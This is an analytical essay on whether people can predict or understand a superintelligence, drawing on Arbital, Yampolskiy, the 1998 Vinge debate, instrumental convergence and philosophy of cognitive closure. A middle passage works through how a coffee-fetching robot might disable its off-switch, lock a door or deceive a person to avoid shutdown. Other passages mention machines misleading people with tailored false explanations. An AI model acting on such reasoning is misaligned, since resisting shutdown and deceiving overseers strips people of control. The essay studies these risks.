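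Arbital resolves a similar puzzle with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will pick, you can give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you, because the move probably has a strength you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you should expect to win sooner, because the move was chosen at random and is probably bad.

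A wolf could in principle reason the same way about a man who walks calmly towards it. The man's calm is good news for the wolf if he is a fool, but bad news if he is clever, even though the wolf has no idea what a clever man is relying on.

An agent can also surprise people without being smarter than they are. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Such an agent may be smarter than they are, or it may be less competent overall but search a part of the possibilities that people find difficult. An unexpected move by a machine is therefore poor evidence that the machine is more intelligent than the person it surprised.

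An intelligence gap does not always produce surprise. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player, so a superintelligence would have no advantage. Yudkowsky points out that this holds only while the players are limited to moves on the board. He imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

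Yudkowsky also describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they could not recognize its strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but would not see from a sketch why an air conditioner should work. He specifies that nobody explains the device or switches it on, so the example shows that the air conditioner is unforeseeable, but not whether it would still be incomprehensible after an explanation or a demonstration.

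### A lower bound on the result

Under a few assumptions, an observer can work out a minimum for how well a more capable agent's plan will serve the agent's goal. Suppose the observer knows what the agent wants, and the agent's options include every plan the observer can think of. Suppose also that the agent correctly judges how well each option serves its goal and takes the best one. Let U(p) be the value of a plan p by the agent's preferences, b the best plan the observer sees, and a the plan the agent chooses. Since b is one of the agent's options and a is the best of them, U(a) ≥ U(b).

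For example, if the observer sees three plans worth 4, 6 and 7 to the agent, he should expect a result worth at least 7. He can rule out the plans worth 4 and 6, but he cannot predict which action the agent will take, because it may choose the plan worth 7 or one he has never thought of, worth 8 or 800. If the results are uncertain, these numbers are averages over the possible results, and a plan worth 7 can still fail.

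Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent that meets this standard "instrumentally efficient" relative to the observer. The bound is most useful for rejecting bad predictions. If somebody claims that a machine built to make paperclips would follow plan X, and you can think of a plan Y that would make more paperclips, you have reason to doubt the claim. The machine won't necessarily choose Y, because it may have found something better. If it does choose X, you probably overlooked a flaw in Y or underestimated X. Many stories about hostile machines fail this test because the plot depends on the machine missing something that the hero notices.

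Small mistakes by the agent weaken the bound only a little. Suppose the agent can misjudge the value of any plan by up to 1. It might rate the plan worth 7 at 6 and the plan worth 6 at 7, and choose the worse one. But it would never choose a plan worth less than 5, because it would rate that plan below 6 and the plan worth 7 at 6 or higher. In general, errors of up to e lower the bound by 2e.

Larger failures of judgement can make the bound useless, even for a very powerful agent. Companies have far more knowledge and labour than any one person, but Arbital notes that their share prices often rise as soon as they dismiss a chief executive or correct some other mistake that investors had recognized for years. A reader who commented on the article objected that people usually worry about systems that are smarter in *some* ways, and that almost nothing of interest requires superiority in every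 way. This is a good objection to relying on the bound too widely, because a machine like the lopsided one Conitzer described could kill everyone with an engineered organism while making mistakes elsewhere that any person could spot.

The condition about options can also fail. A wolf can smell an elk upwind and a man can't, so a man looking for an elk may do worse than a wolf following its best plan.

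Even where every condition holds, the bound covers only what the agent values. If a machine's goal is to cure as many patients as possible, an observer can expect at least as many cures as his own best plan would produce. He can't infer anything from this about how the machine will treat people and things that don't affect the number of cures.

More basically, the wolf in the story doesn't know what the man wants. Suppose it can reason about plans and their values, and sees that the man could kill it, catch it or drive it away. A hunter might value these at 7, 6 and 4. A biologist who wants to fit the wolf with a radio collar might value them at 0, 7 and 1. Each man will get a result worth at least 7 to him, which the hunter can get by killing the wolf but the biologist can get only if it lives. A wolf that can't tell which man it has met therefore learns almost nothing about its fate from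 the bound. People who build a machine are better placed than the wolf to the extent that they know the machine's goals.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
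2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The proof is a general version of the remark about Deep Blue. Step 1 doesn't specify whether the person can predict all of the machine's decisions or only some. The later steps are plausible only if it means all, because somebody who can match ninety-nine of a machine's decisions out of a hundred may still do far worse on the last one. So the proof shows at most that each person fails to predict at least one decision, not necessarily the same one, which is much weaker than showing that nobody can predict any. Similarly, a dog cannot predict everything its owner does, but it can still correctly predict what its owner will do after picking up the car keys.

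The move from step 2 to step 3 also needs more support. A person who owned a copy of the machine could run it to see what the original would decide, without becoming any smarter. A person with a few centuries to think might reach the same decisions as a weakly superhuman mind unaided. The proof therefore works only if people predict without such help and in roughly the time the machine takes. These assumptions are reasonable in most practical cases, but they are not part of the definition of superintelligence.

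Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict outcomes. He writes that the developers of superhuman game-playing systems could predict only that their system would try to win, "and win it did". He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the two parties. This is true at most of actions. Outcomes often become easier to predict as the gap widens, since a spectator who would hesitate to pick the winner between two grandmasters will confidently bet on either of them against a beginner.

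Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still aim for safer AI. That doesn't follow from the proof, because people can be sure of a limit on a process without being able to predict the process. Few people know the thousandth digit of pi, but anyone who understands decimal notation knows it lies between 0 and 9. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given behaviour. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, especially those written with a proof in mind. Nobody has such a proof for anything like a superintelligence, and finding one might be hopeless in practice, but that would be a separate argument.

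### The exchange of 1998

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked a group of scientists, philosophers and writers to criticize Vinge's idea of the singularity. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Bostrom, Drexler and I. J. Good among those invited. The comments and Vinge's replies led to two weeks of open argument on the Extropians email list that September.

People on the list had already argued about prediction in July, when one member claimed that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson (1998) answered that the member probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could. His reply shows that one person's failure to find a method is weak evidence that none exists. But physicists already had a method for black holes,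 and his reply didn't include one for superintelligence.

In his comment *Singularity and Predictability*, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom doubted that the world after the singularity would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to begin colonizing space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several independent, competing agents, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also thought people should be able to influence what the new minds valued, because people would create them or perhaps become them. Someone who knew which values were common among the most influential people at the time could then list a fairly small number of possible futures, each maximizing one of those values.

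None of these predictions depends on how humans treat animals, but each depends on a condition. A machine has a reason to expand into space if it wants something that more matter and energy would help it get. A machine that cared only about running one city well would have much less reason. The prediction about economic rationality applies only if there are several competing agents, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be. The most detailed prediction, which is based on the makers' values, works only if the makers succeed in passing those values on, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that they will. If the makers fail, they lose their advantage over the wolf, which is that they know the stronger party's goal.

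In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney responds to the comparison of humans with insects. He argues that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people means little. He thinks it makes more sense to ask whether an insect's simple model of the world works when the insect meets a human, and often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around humans without predicting most of what humans do. Finney concludes that people might likewise predict those aspects of a superior mind that they can describe in their own terms.

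Finney's argument works well against the claim that a weaker mind can predict nothing. But an insect's model of people is reliable only while they keep doing the kinds of things its ancestors survived. Running from footsteps helps a cockroach avoid being stepped on, but it doesn't help against poisoned bait.

Vinge conceded a good deal in his replies. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still thought it very credible that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. His intuition also still favoured a stronger claim of unknowability, but he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might not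 be much deeper than a human's, and the mind would be superior because of a vast amount of processing below awareness. People could imagine such a creature fairly easily, as somebody with extraordinarily good intuition.

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found little to object to in the phrase Vinge now preferred, "qualitatively less understandable". But the weaker phrase was also vaguer. Vinge wrote in a post to the list (Finney and colleagues) that his point did not specify or restrict what the world would be like after the singularity. Hanson gave up in frustration and replied that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. That conclusion has almost no detail and is compatible with each of Bostrom's predictions. Three days later Vinge again compared the coming change to the difference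 between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human, though his more careful claim did not need the comparison.

### Predictions without a known goal

People who don't know a machine's goal may still be able to predict some of the steps it would take toward it, because the same steps are useful for many different goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced goal-driven systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it *instrumental convergence*. A step is instrumental if an agent takes it to achieve something else, as when people earn money to spend it.

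In an example from Arbital, someone finds a giant alien machine. They could guess that its metal pipes are made of a hard material to keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently from one place to another. They would have good reason to think that the machine serves *some* goal, without knowing which. People may therefore be more certain of an agent's intermediate steps than of its aims, which partly makes up for the wolf's ignorance in the earlier example.

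The argument depends on premises about an agent's goals, not on what happened to lions and gorillas. The agent must want something that it can still affect, and more time, power or material must help it get that thing. It must choose actions because it expects them to serve the goal, and nothing else it cares about may outweigh the advantage. An agent could satisfy these premises without being more intelligent than people, although a more intelligent one would probably be better at finding actions that serve its goal.

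Critics object most often to the premises. In a public debate in 2019, Yann LeCun argued that machines have no evolved drive to survive or dominate, an objection that optimists also made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off. LeCun answered that designers could add safeguards to the robot's objective, and would have to be very stupid to leave them out of a powerful machine.

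Russell and LeCun each have a point, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch, as Russell says. If the designers deduct 0.05 for disabling the switch, the expected score for doing so falls to 0.95, and the robot leaves the switch alone, as LeCun says.

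The reply to LeCun is that this penalty covers only the method the designers thought of. The robot could still gain the same 0.01 without the penalty by locking the kitchen door or persuading the person that the switch is broken. Designers would need a safeguard that covers every way of avoiding the switch, including ways they can't list. They may manage this, but the argument still shows that a machine can resist being switched off without any animal instinct, so rejecting the comparison with animals is not enough to refute the prediction.

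Some writers claim more than the argument supports. Yampolskiy, for example, writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. A machine whose only goal was to switch itself off by five o'clock would be an exception, however intelligent it was. Bostrom is more cautious and claims only that the argument holds for a wide range of goals and situations. Somebody who accepts his version can predict that many machines would have a reason to gather resources, but not which resources they would gather first, or how.

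### Limits on every mind

A weaker mind can also predict that a stronger one won't do what is physically impossible, even without knowing its goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another commentator in 1998, proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities, in a passage that Yampolskiy also quotes. If current physics is right, no mind can send a signal faster than light or perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge recalled once suggesting that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that were unattainable.

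Such exclusions are only as reliable as the science behind them. Yampolskiy reports an argument that people know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to say that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. He also reports the opposing argument, that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the means available in the twentieth, and that people today have no special reason to think they are the first to know the true laws of the universe. The opposing argument is stronger for human psychology, where people keep discovering new ways to influence one another, than for chemical reactions.

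Chaos limits prediction even for a mind that knows all the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1. If the first measurement is wrong by a thousandth, the forecast lasts about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about ten days, and one a million times more precise adds about twenty. Better instruments and faster calculation therefore bring rapidly diminishing returns, and quantum effects leave some error that no instrument can remove. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes the argument that, beyond some point, more intelligence is of limited benefit for this reason.

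A superintelligence would have ways around some of the limits that chaos puts on prediction. It could predict the average behaviour of a chaotic system, as people predict that July will be warmer than January. It could intervene repeatedly and correct its course, or choose plans that work whatever happens, as people put roofs on houses without knowing when it will rain. So chaos counts mainly against scenarios in which the machine foresees a long chain of events in detail and starts it with a single action, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be weak.

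Missing data limits a mind in a simpler way. If a coin landed centuries ago and left no trace of which side came up, no amount of thinking will recover the answer. Similarly, Arbital notes that a superintelligence might well not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. People still shouldn't expect to predict *how* its estimate will be wrong. If they had good reason to think the estimate was 10 per cent too high, the superintelligence could find the same reason and correct the estimate.

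The story of the wolf and the gun leaves out all of these limits, because the man in it sees the wolf clearly and his shot goes where he aims. A real hunter at two hundred metres may understand ballistics perfectly and still miss because he can't measure a gust of wind halfway to the wolf.

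## Theory: whether human understanding has a limit like the wolf's

A wolf that lived among hunters for a thousand years would presumably still not understand a gun, much as Vinge expected that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human understanding. People would be in the same position only if a superintelligence understood things that no human ever could. Vinge and Urban assumed such a gap with little argument. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether one could exist, mostly without machines in mind.

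### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property or theory. He writes that a monkey may be able to grasp things a rat cannot, and that we may be able to grasp things a monkey cannot. Monkeys presumably cannot conceive of electrons, but electrons exist all the same. The limit is in the monkey's mind and doesn't make electrons mysterious in themselves.

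McGinn also imagines a mind built the way David Hume thought human minds were built, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could never think of atoms. It might still notice that ice melts and wonder why, and it would go on wondering forever. His general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every mind has particular ways of forming concepts, which it owes to its biology.
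2. In rats and monkeys, those ways leave some real properties out of reach.
3. Nothing guarantees that the human ways of forming concepts reach every real property.
4. So there may be true theories that no human could ever understand.

The conclusion is only that there *may* be such theories. McGinn goes further about consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people can never form a concept of that property. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and he argues that studying the brain won't reveal the link either. Even if he is right, a machine that understood consciousness would not obviously gain anything like a gun. The species analogy requires a concept that people can't form and that is also useful against them.

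Thomas Nagel also argues that there could be properties humans can never grasp, since what exists does not depend on what people can think. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. He considers it a truism of biology that human thought has limits. Jerry Fodor argues, without relying on biology, that every finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent (summarized in Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*). Humans are such a system, so he concludes that there are bound to be thoughts they are unequipped to think.

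Fodor's argument applies equally to a superintelligence, which would also be finite and have a structure. There would be thoughts it could not have, perhaps including some that humans have easily. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's work for the London Review of Books, Fodor suggests that humans may not be smart enough for the problem of consciousness, or may be "smart in the wrong way". Two minds that are smart in different ways could each be unable to grasp some of the other's concepts, and so could surprise each other, without either being superior in the way the hunter is to the wolf.

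The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an evolutionary reason to expect limits. He argues that natural selection selects against waste, and brains able to understand the universe would have been wasteful if our ancestors could spread their genes without them. But the same argument would rule out understanding electrons or prime numbers, which no ancestor needed to understand either. People do understand them, so human ability already exceeds what survival required, and the requirements of survival can't show where that ability stops.

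In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a hostile review of McGinn's book, Dennett (1991) attacks the monkey example. The monkey cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. Dennett asks McGinn for a creature that definitely understands some question and definitely could never understand the answer, and he wants a real one, which rules out the Humean mind McGinn invented.

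This is a good reply to McGinn on consciousness, but it gives little reassurance about superintelligence. If monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, people wouldn't be baffled by matters so far beyond them that they couldn't even ask about them. Before guns arrived, wolves had no sense that anything was missing from their picture of the world. People wouldn't notice closure like the monkey's, so their not having noticed it is no evidence against it.

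### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Whether human understanding would hit a limit like the wolf's depends on the kind of superintelligence people face. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds, organized so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter.

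A speed superintelligence is much like Vinge's weakly superhuman mind, and a human could have had each of its thoughts. In a collective superintelligence made of human-like minds, people could understand each member's contribution, though perhaps nobody could follow the whole. People already live with this kind of limit, as when a hunter relies on a gun he could not have invented.

Only a quality superintelligence would necessarily think in ways that humans might be unable to understand. Bostrom explains quality partly by pointing to animals, whose intelligence is of lower quality than ours. This comparison makes the idea clear enough, but citing the idea in support of the species analogy would be circular, because the idea came from that comparison.

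### The universality claim

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure altogether. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a related argument in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that superintelligent machines might one day exist, but had "real trouble" with the idea that they would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs.

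Aaronson's reason comes from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check whether every bracket in an arbitrarily long formula has a partner, because with enough open brackets it runs out of states to keep count. A Turing machine, which also has an unlimited tape to write on, can do this easily. Aaronson says that no further machine surpasses Turing machines in the same way, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, although some are much slower.

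Applied to minds, the argument needs these steps:

1. A superintelligence does all its thinking by computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. A person with a pencil and enough paper can act as a universal computer.
4. So a person could carry out, step by step, any thinking that a superintelligence does.
5. Anyone who can carry out a piece of thinking can understand it.
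6. So people could understand anything that a superintelligence thinks, given enough time and paper.

If this argument works, the wolf analogy fails because humans can follow written instructions for an arbitrary task and wolves cannot. That ability would be a threshold with no second one above it for a machine to cross, so the gap between wolves and humans could not occur again between humans and machines.

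The first four steps are fairly secure. Mathematicians have described machines that could compute more than a Turing machine, but nobody knows how to build one. The third step requires the person to have writing materials, because a brain on its own has a finite number of states and so is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton, though an enormous one.

The fifth step is the doubtful one. Imagine an immortal dog, trained to press one of two levers depending on the colour of a light. With a suitable apparatus attached to the levers, it could work through a program that solves problems in integral calculus. Nobody believes the dog would then understand calculus, so carrying out a computation is not enough for understanding. John Searle made a similar point with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing what any of the symbols mean.

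A defender of universality can answer that a person carrying out the steps can also look them over, notice a pattern and form a new concept to describe it. This is close to Deutsch's own version, which is about explanation more than calculation. He holds that a mind that can create explanations at all can create any explanation, and that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory. He thinks appealing to a realm that only superhuman minds could explain is no better than appealing to the supernatural. McGinn would reply that electrons aren't supernatural just because monkeys can't grasp them. Deutsch can say that monkeys create no explanations, so we can't infer anything from them about a species that does. The argument then depends on the range of concepts humans can form. McGinn doubts that this range is unlimited, and the theory of computation doesn't settle the question.

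### From "in principle" to "in practice"

Even if the argument succeeds and people could in principle follow any machine's thinking, they could be too slow to do so in practice. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second finishes a computation of 10¹⁵ steps in one second. A person who performs one operation a second, without sleeping or making mistakes, would need about 32 million years.

Aaronson wrote in 2008 that people could understand history after a singularity only by playing it "in extreme slow motion". He later conjectured that a reasonably intelligent human could perfectly understand any AI that can physically exist if it were slowed down by some factor *k*. He allowed that *k* could be around 10²⁰. At that rate, one second of the machine's thinking would last more than three trillion years, over two hundred times the present age of the universe. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers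 Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy, as well as whether it can be computed at all.

Time is not the only obstacle to understanding. If eight billion people shared the 10¹⁵ steps equally, each would have 125,000 to do, or about 35 hours' work. Many computations can't be divided this way, because each step needs the result of the one before. Even when the work can be divided, each person would finish their 125,000 small sums without any idea what they were for.

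A reasonable test of understanding is whether a person can deal with changed cases, and someone can follow every step of a proof without passing it. Suppose a chess computer sacrifices its queen and proves that this forces checkmate in twelve moves, counting the sacrifice as the first. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, the proof has 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. Someone who checked them all would know that the sacrifice works, but if you moved one pawn and asked whether it still worked, they would have to start again. A player who sees that the sacrifice lures away the only piece guarding the king could often answer at once.

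Summaries and teaching can help people understand a machine's plan. "It lures away the guard" can replace 177,147 lines because the lines share a reason. Students learn in a few years algebra that took mathematicians many centuries to develop, and machines have already taught chess grandmasters a few new concepts. So the estimate of 32 million years applies only to someone who gets no help and looks for no pattern.

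But a short summary is possible only if there is a pattern to summarize, and some results may have no explanation shorter than the full calculation. The listener also has to trust the teacher or check the summary. If a summary of the chess proof is wrong about 1 per cent of the lines, testing 500 lines at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of catching a mistake. But a dishonest teacher needs to misstate only one line, which the same test would find less than once in 300 tries.

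### Tools, notation and other people

Boudry and colleagues argue that a limit on the unaided brain does not show a limit on people with tools. They grant that the brain has limits, and they do not claim that a person could simulate everything. But people extend their brains with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and one another, and nobody knows of an end to the ways these extensions can be combined. They conclude that anyone who calls a question permanently closed should show that no possible combination of such aids would bring people closer to an answer.

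Tools can plausibly extend human understanding as they extend the senses. People can't see ultraviolet light, but instruments convert it into something they can see. No scientist could model the Earth's climate in her head, but scientists can model it with computers. Dennett thinks that the brains people are born with could not even manage long division without pencil and paper. Collaboration extends understanding further. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community does.

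They also distinguish having an accurate theory of something from being able to picture what the theory describes, since "understanding" can mean either. A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, shows the difference. Each new dimension doubles the number of corners, so a square has 4, a cube 8 and a tesseract 16. Joining the matching corners of two cubes gives a tesseract's edges. Each cube has 12 edges and the joins add 8, so a tesseract has 12 + 12 + 8, or 32. Anyone can follow this, but it is doubtful whether even mathematicians can picture a tesseract.

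Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue against McGinn that a theory can be baffling and still within human reach. McGinn wants to show that the true theory of consciousness is beyond us, but in their view his arguments concern only how baffling people would find it. Physicists find quantum mechanics baffling too, yet they use it to make extremely accurate predictions. The wolf in the species analogy has neither a theory of the gun nor a picture of how it works, but an accurate theory alone is enough for many kinds of defence. Engineers, for example, can shield equipment from radiation without being able to picture a particle in two places at once.

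Closure can also be milder. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) considers alien scientists who describe the world in ways humans cannot understand, although humans could describe the same things in their own ways. A bat and a person can both find a wall, the bat by echoes and the person by sight. If a superintelligence were like the alien scientists, people might never understand its notes but could still work out what it was building.

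All this gives good reason to doubt that closure has been proved, but it doesn't prove that people can understand everything. Nobody could rule out every possible combination of tools, as pessimists are asked to do, even if some question really were closed. Optimists could not show that every question is open, either.

The tools also take time to develop. People needed centuries to build the mathematics and institutions behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. Boudry and colleagues themselves think that if science has a limit, progress is more likely to become slower and more expensive than to stop abruptly. Such a slowdown would be enough to leave people far behind a machine that did not slow down. And if only another superintelligence could explain the first one, people would have to trust its explanation without being able to check it.

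### Yampolskiy on incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy's paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* argues for a limit without relying on McGinn's claims about concepts. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. Some machine decisions depend on billions of factors, and a completely accurate explanation has to include them all. The machine can't always shorten the explanation without losing information. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,022 shorter strings of at least one digit, so no code can match every ten-digit string with its own shorter string. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so they won't be able to completely understand some explanations.

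Yampolskiy adds two supporting arguments, and neither is strong. He predicts a barrier at any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and the human population is far too small for us to expect anyone to reach it. The absence of such scores doesn't show that any concept requires one. He also cites Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. A superintelligence that used the same system could not prove them either, so the theorem doesn't show that it would surpass humans.

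The weakest step is requiring an explanation to be complete. Yampolskiy's example is a program that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide on mortgages. He says that an explanation naming only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. But suppose an applicant falls 20 points short of a pass, her debts and a missed payment cost her 30 points, and the other 98 facts together never change a score by more than 5. "You were refused because of your debts and the missed payment" leaves out almost everything, but she can learn from it why she was refused and what she would have to change. If the other facts could change a score by 40 points, the same sentence might badly mislead her. If understanding required a complete explanation, nobody would understand why a dropped cup breaks, because nobody can list its atoms. Requiring completeness also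 fails to distinguish between the two mortgage cases, where the difference is how much the omitted facts could change the score.

Part of the argument holds despite this objection. A decision might depend on thousands of small factors, none of which stands out, so that any short explanation would be misleading. Yampolskiy also warns that a machine could tailor false explanations to what it knew about its listeners. But he concedes that people with infinite time would belong to the same class of computing machine as a superintelligence. He concludes that they would fail in practice, which is a different limit from the monkey's.

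### Three meanings of "could not grasp"

When somebody says that people could not grasp a superintelligence's methods, the sentence can mean any of these:

- No human could form the necessary concept, even with unlimited time and help.
- No human could form it in time to act.
- No human happened to think of it beforehand.

Each claim implies the ones below it, but not the ones above. A chess player who overlooks a queen sacrifice but sees the point as soon as it is played merely didn't think of it. A coded message illustrates the claim about time. Suppose an enemy intercepts an order to attack at dawn and knows how the code works, but must find the key among 2⁵⁶ possibilities. At a million keys a second, trying them all would take more than two thousand years. The attack will surprise the enemy even though they have every concept they need to understand the order.

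The wolf illustrates the strongest claim, that it could never form the concept. This is partly an assumption about wolves, and tests on apes have some bearing on it. Since the strongest claim implies the other two, the wolf illustrates them as well, which makes the story easy to misuse. A listener with good reason to accept that people might not think of a machine's method may conclude that people could never understand it.

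The warning "expect means you did not think of" needs only the weakest claim. A warning that people would be unable to respond needs the claim about time, at least if they have no defence that works against methods they don't understand. Neither warning needs cognitive closure. Even if Deutsch and Aaronson are right about what humans can understand in principle, a machine could carry out in an afternoon a plan that people would need a year to work out. And if McGinn is right that some theories are closed to humans, those theories might still have no military use.

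Whether time or closure is the problem matters in practice. If it is time, people can make the machine wait while they study its plans and build tools to check them, although this delays its help and a less careful competitor may not wait. If it is closure, waiting won't give people the missing concept, and they face the same dilemma as Conitzer's ants.

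## Laboratory experiments on how human and animal minds differ

Many differences between humans and wolves might explain why only humans made guns. Humans might remember more, learn faster, understand causes they can't see, or teach one another. Applying the analogy to machines requires knowing which of these differences matter, because a machine could surpass people in some of these ways and not others.

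Most of the relevant experiments compare people with apes, their closest relatives. If even chimpanzees lack an ability, wolves probably lack it too, although dogs do better than chimpanzees on some social tasks.

### Apes and two-year-olds

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half to test two explanations of human ability. If humans have more general intelligence, remembering better, learning faster and planning further ahead, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every task. If humans instead have special skills for learning from one another, and build their other abilities on these, children too young to read or do sums should beat apes at social tasks but not physical ones.

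In the physical tasks, participants kept track of a hidden reward, compared quantities or chose a tool that would work. In the social tasks, they followed somebody's gaze, used hints about where food was, or copied a solution. This table gives the percentage of correct responses for each group:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
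| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Seeing what somebody tried and failed to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Finding food by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Finding food by how it changes the look of what hides it | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Reaching food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |

The averages fit the second explanation very well, but the tie on physical tasks is partly due to the weight given to the stick task. That task had only one trial, yet it counts as much towards the average as another tool task with fifteen. Leaving it out of the four tasks about causes would raise the children's average on them from 65 to about 80 per cent and lower the chimpanzees' from 66 to about 63. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that children did better on the three causal tasks that require a judgement before any handling. They suggested that the distinctively human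 skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Humans designed and ran the tasks, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, although earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a member of their own species. The experiment also stops at age two and a half, so it can't show that early social skills produce the much larger differences between adults.

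Two-year-olds know no more about gunpowder than chimpanzees do, and neither group could have made a gun, but the children are already very good at copying people who know more than they do.

### Ayumu and the numerals

Better memory doesn't seem to separate humans from chimpanzees, and for a while many people believed that chimpanzees' memory was better. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa tested three chimpanzee mothers and their young. Numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which the chimpanzees had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Ayumu, a young male, could do this after seeing the numerals for only 210 milliseconds, and none of nine people came close to his accuracy. Matsuzawa speculated in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* that human ancestors had traded this sharp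 memory for abilities such as language.

But Ayumu had practised extensively and the people hadn't practised at all. The psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson pointed this out in a passage that Collins quotes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* to correct his own earlier post. After practising the task, two people matched Ayumu's accuracy, and in another experiment two university students did substantially better than he had. Four people are a tiny sample, but they are enough to show that humans can match Ayumu. The difference that Matsuzawa proposed his trade-off to explain probably doesn't exist.

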